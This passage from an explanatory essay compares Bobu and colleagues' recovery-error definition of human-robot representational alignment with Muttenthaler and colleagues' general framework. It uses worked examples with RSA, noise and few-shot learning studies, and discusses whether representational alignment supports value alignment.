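Bobu's formula is one of many possible alignment functions in the position paper's framework. Muttenthaler and colleagues call an alignment function symmetric if swapping the two systems leaves the score unchanged, and directional if it measures one system against the other. The recovery error is directional. A robot that tracks the mug's tilt, its distance from the laptop and eight irrelevant measurements can reproduce a person's two features exactly, but nobody could work out the eight measurements from the two features. The position paper recommends symmetric functions for researchers who only want to describe how two systems relate. Bobu and colleagues want to change one of the systems. They define the alignment problem as finding the robot representation that scores highest against a fixed human representation.

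Both groups worry that the map between two systems can be too flexible, but for different reasons. Bobu and colleagues want a linear map because a robot can learn one from few human labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that when representations have many dimensions, some neural network can probably turn one into the other, so a good match would mean little. They add that even linear regression is sometimes too flexible.

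The penalty on the length of the robot's feature list fits the framework less well, because it depends on the robot alone. With λ at 0.0001, a perfect copy of a person's two-feature representation scores −0.0002, and a perfect copy of a ten-feature one scores −0.001. Robot and person agree completely in both cases, but the scores differ because the formula combines agreement with a preference for short lists.

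That preference makes sense if alignment is a goal. For Bobu, a low score is a fault in the robot that should be fixed. Under the general definition, alignment is a quantity to measure, and a low value may be interesting in itself. The researchers who found a correlation of 0.49 between monkeys and people were not trying to raise it. Sometimes researchers want less alignment. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of combining several models into one system, which works better if the models represent things differently.

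The two definitions also differ in which aspects of a scene count. Bobu and colleagues assume that people represent only what matters for the task at hand. Colour may well decide which of three mugs someone picks as the odd one out, but it is irrelevant to carrying a mug past a laptop. A robot that stopped tracking colour would score better under Bobu's formula but worse when its representation was compared with how people see mugs in general.

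For such general comparisons, the position paper advises testing on stimuli that are as varied as possible. In ordinary photographs, for example, certain shapes tend to go with certain textures, which can hide differences in the cues that a person and a model rely on. The robot that learned to avoid the left side of the desk because the laptop always stood there has the same problem on a smaller scale.

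Finally, most of the studies in the position paper use fixed items such as pictures, whereas a robot acts in a scene and changes it. Bobu's formula partly allows for this because its inputs are histories of observations, so a whole motion can count as one item. Some researchers object more fundamentally. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Muttenthaler and colleagues cite, emphasised a system's interaction with its surroundings over its internal representations. On that view, comparing tables of representations may be a mistake. Muttenthaler and colleagues answer that an internal response counts as a representation to the extent that it functions as one in behaviour, and that aligning such responses has brought practical benefits.

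### Two robots with the same RSA score

A small example shows how far the two approaches can disagree. Let $a$ be 1 if the mug is tilted and 0 if it is upright, and let $b$ be 1 if the mug is near the laptop and 0 if it is far away. The person represents each of the four possible scenes as the pair $(a, b)$. Robot 1 represents them as $(10a,\ 0.1b)$, which includes both features but multiplies tilt by 10 and divides nearness to the laptop by 10. Robot 2 represents only $a$.

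Dividing Robot 1's first number by 10 and multiplying its second by 10 gives the person's pair exactly, so its recovery error is 0. Robot 2 has to estimate $b$ from $a$. Bobu's formula has no intercept (a constant added to every estimate), so the best estimate it allows is $a/2$. The squared errors over the four scenes are 0, 0.25, 1 and 0.25, for a total of 1.5. With λ at 0.0001, Robot 1 scores −0.0002 and Robot 2 scores −1.5001.

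RSA cannot distinguish between the robots here. The table below gives the straight-line (Euclidean) distances for the six pairs of scenes, with two pairs in each row.

| The two scenes differ in | Person | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tilt only | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| laptop only | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| both | 1.41 | 10.0005 | 1 |

Both robots' distances have a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with the person's distances. Overall scale does not affect correlation, and Robot 1's distances are almost exactly ten times Robot 2's, because a change in tilt counts a hundred times as much as a change in the laptop's proximity. Robot 1 has all the information it needs to protect the laptop, but that information hardly affects its distances.

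Some researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves. This would separate the robots, giving 0.87 for Robot 1 and 0.50 for Robot 2. But the improvement depends on ranking 10.0005 above 10, a difference too small for any real measurement to detect.

When a robot's readings are noisy, the RSA score can be a better measure than a recovery error calculated on clean data. If Robot 1's second number carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise is as large as the whole difference between near and far, and it swamps $b$. Multiplying by 10 to recover $b$ also multiplies the noise, so the expected error over the four scenes rises from 0 to 4, compared with 1.5 for Robot 2. Refitting the map to the noisy readings lowers the error to about 1.1, mainly by giving the laptop reading little weight. The same noise in the tilt reading would do almost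 no harm. A recovery error calculated on clean data leaves out these effects, and the RSA score, which treats the two robots as alike, would be closer to the truth.

Bobu's formula can account for noise if the researcher scores the robot on real sensor readings, which Bobu and colleagues say may be noisy. When novices taught Bobu's earlier feature-learning method, noisy features removed its clear advantage.

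The recovery error also depends on the units of the person's features, but not on the units of the robot's. If a researcher records $b$ for the person as 0 or 0.1 instead of 0 or 1, Robot 2's error drops from 1.5 to 0.015, and a robot that cannot detect laptops looks nearly perfect. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that both linear regression and RSA with Euclidean distances treat large differences as more important than small ones, even though a system may use a faint signal just as much as a strong one.

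Noise also matters in the example of two systems that divide their neurons 99 to 1 between two signals. If each neuron in a system of 100 has independent noise, averaging 99 of them reduces the noise about tenfold, so the signal carried by the single neuron is about ten times noisier than the other. A roboticist who knows that the sensors are accurate can rely on the recovery error, but someone who doesn't know this should check how strongly the robot represents each feature.

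### Judging photographs and judging motions

The 1.46 million odd-one-out judgments that vision researchers used in 2023 came from a 2020 study of object photographs by Martin Hebart and colleagues. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, Hebart's team fitted a model that gave each object a list of numbers, $w$, and predicted which two of three objects a person would see as most alike:

$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ are most alike}) = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot w_j}}{e^{w_i \cdot w_j} + e^{w_i \cdot w_k} + e^{w_j \cdot w_k}}$$

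The product $w_i \cdot w_j$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when both objects have high values in the same places. A penalty on the size of the entries pushed many of them to zero. The fitted model had 49 interpretable dimensions, which predicted individual choices well.

Unlike the researchers in Bobu's experiments, Hebart and colleagues did not choose the dimensions in advance. But their model describes objects in general, so the dimensions that separate mugs from laptops don't capture how close a particular mug is to a particular laptop, or whether anyone objects to that distance. Bobu's participants compared motions, in which that distance can vary.

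The 2023 study led by Lukas Muttenthaler used Hebart's judgments only to add a linear transformation to a vision model. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues later retrained the models themselves in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, revised 2025). Human judgments are expensive, so they began by adjusting one large vision model until it chose the same odd one out as people 61.7% of the time. The highest score they could expect was about 66.7%, because people disagree with one another. This "teacher" model then picked the odd one out in sets of three photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and the researchers trained other models to reproduce its answers.

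The biggest improvement came on comparisons between broadly different categories. The original models matched the majority human answer on 36% to 57% of these, where guessing would give 33%. The retrained models matched it on 66% to 69%. This is higher than the 62% agreement among people, which is possible because the majority answer is more consistent than any one person's. One original model had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After retraining, it placed them near other animals.

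The retrained models were also more accurate in 32 of 40 tests that required learning new categories from one labelled picture each. On a set of natural photographs that most vision models misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that human similarity judgments can help a machine learn from little data, as Bobu hopes. It is only indirect evidence about robots, because the models learned to name pictures, not to satisfy anyone's preferences. The judgments also came from a large pool of people, whereas Bobu's robot has to suit its individual user.

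### Does more alignment help?

Bobu claims that a robot should need less human input to learn what a person wants if the person's task representation is easy to recover from the robot's. Most research on the benefits of representational alignment tests a broader claim.

The result that seems most awkward for the claim is the U-shaped pattern among vision models, in which partly aligned models were the worst at learning from a single example. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, had predicted it from a simple model of teaching. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it closer to a tiger than to a horse?", and the student interprets each answer using its own representation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the correct answer is the opposite in the student's representation. The useful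 information in each answer, in bits, is then

$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1 - \varepsilon) \log_2 (1 - \varepsilon)$$

and the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to $1/C$. A perfectly aligned student has $\varepsilon = 0$ and gets one full bit per answer. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the student needs nearly twice as many answers, at 0.3 more than eight times as many, and at 0.5 the answers carry no information at all. Beyond that point learning gets easier again. A student who knows that 90% of the answers are reversed can flip them all and do as well as one for whom only 10% are.

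To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured the models' alignment against more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The most aligned models did best in every comparison, so the U was higher at that end. On photographs that fool most models, for example, the five models most aligned by one measure had an average accuracy of 60%, compared with 10% for five models of average alignment and 31% for the five least aligned. Alignment predicted about a fifth of the variation in how well models learned from a single example. The relation was weaker for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the pictures used to measure alignment.

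The experiment supports the U shape more strongly than it supports the explanation for it. In the theory, a badly aligned student has a representation that is mostly the reverse of the teacher's. A model whose representation is unrelated to people's would sit at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, at the bottom of the U. Sucholutsky and Griffiths ranked the models against one another, and a model can rank last without being reversed. They also compared existing models, which differ in design and training as well as in alignment. Muttenthaler's retraining experiments are stronger evidence that alignment itself helps, because they tested the same models before and after retraining.

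The U shape does not contradict Bobu's claim, because they rest on different measures of alignment. Sucholutsky and Griffiths scored alignment by comparing similarities, much as RSA does. In one of their tests of learning, however, they fitted a simple linear classifier to each model's representation using a few labelled pictures, which is close to what Bobu means by easy recovery. Robot 1 in the example above has a mediocre similarity score but still allows perfect linear recovery. Some of the poorly aligned vision models may have been like Robot 1, though nobody has shown that this explains their success.

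Research on learning values comes closer to Bobu's concern. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, collected people's judgments of actions described in text. They then trained AI agents in a multi-armed bandit setting, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and receives a reward for each choice, in this case based on how people had judged the action. The agents had to learn a set of values while avoiding harmful choices. The researchers began with judgments of morality and then covered ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. They found that agents with more human-like representations explored more safely and generalised better.

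This supports the link Bobu draws between representations and learning what people want, and like her work, it concerns adapting to individuals. But the actions were short texts rather than robot arm movements that change a scene. A direct test of her claim would vary how well a robot's representation matches one person's, keep the amount of teaching the same, and measure how well the robot serves that person. Bobu's own experiments on features and similarity judgments are the closest to such a test.

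### Matching behaviour and choosing whom to match

Sucholutsky and Griffiths helped to lead the position paper, but they make a stronger claim in their separate work. In their short summary of this research, they call representational alignment a prerequisite for value alignment, which means making a system pursue what people want or value. The position paper instead concludes that representational alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for two systems to produce the same outputs. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to sorting programs, which can use very different procedures and still return the same list.

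The two statements are compatible if value alignment requires more than matching outputs in a test. A robot that avoids the left side of the desk behaves like one that protects the laptop, until somebody moves the laptop. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly warn that checking a model's outputs cannot establish whether it will stay aligned with people outside the test. Even so, "prerequisite" seems too strong if it means that the robot's representation must resemble the person's in overall structure. Robot 1 could learn to protect the laptop despite an RSA score of 0.50, provided its sensors are accurate.

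A well-aligned representation does not guarantee good behaviour. A robot can represent the laptop perfectly but give its distance the wrong weight, and so carry the coffee over the keyboard. For Bobu and colleagues, the representation should make it possible to express what the person wants, but the robot still has to learn the reward. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly treat representational alignment as one tool among several, useful for finding out why two systems behave differently and for complementing methods that correct behaviour directly. Reis and La Cava (2025) also recommend combining the two approaches in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, although they use "representational alignment" in a third sense, to mean checking and correcting a model's internal workings.

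The position paper briefly discusses two risks. Closer alignment could make AI-generated text, video or conversation harder to distinguish from human work, though this hardly applies to a robot arm. Choosing which people to align with may also introduce unintended biases. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that they measured alignment only with averages over many people, which may not represent any of them. For Bobu, who wants robots to adapt to individuals, this problem arises even with two people, if they share a desk and only one cares about the laptop.
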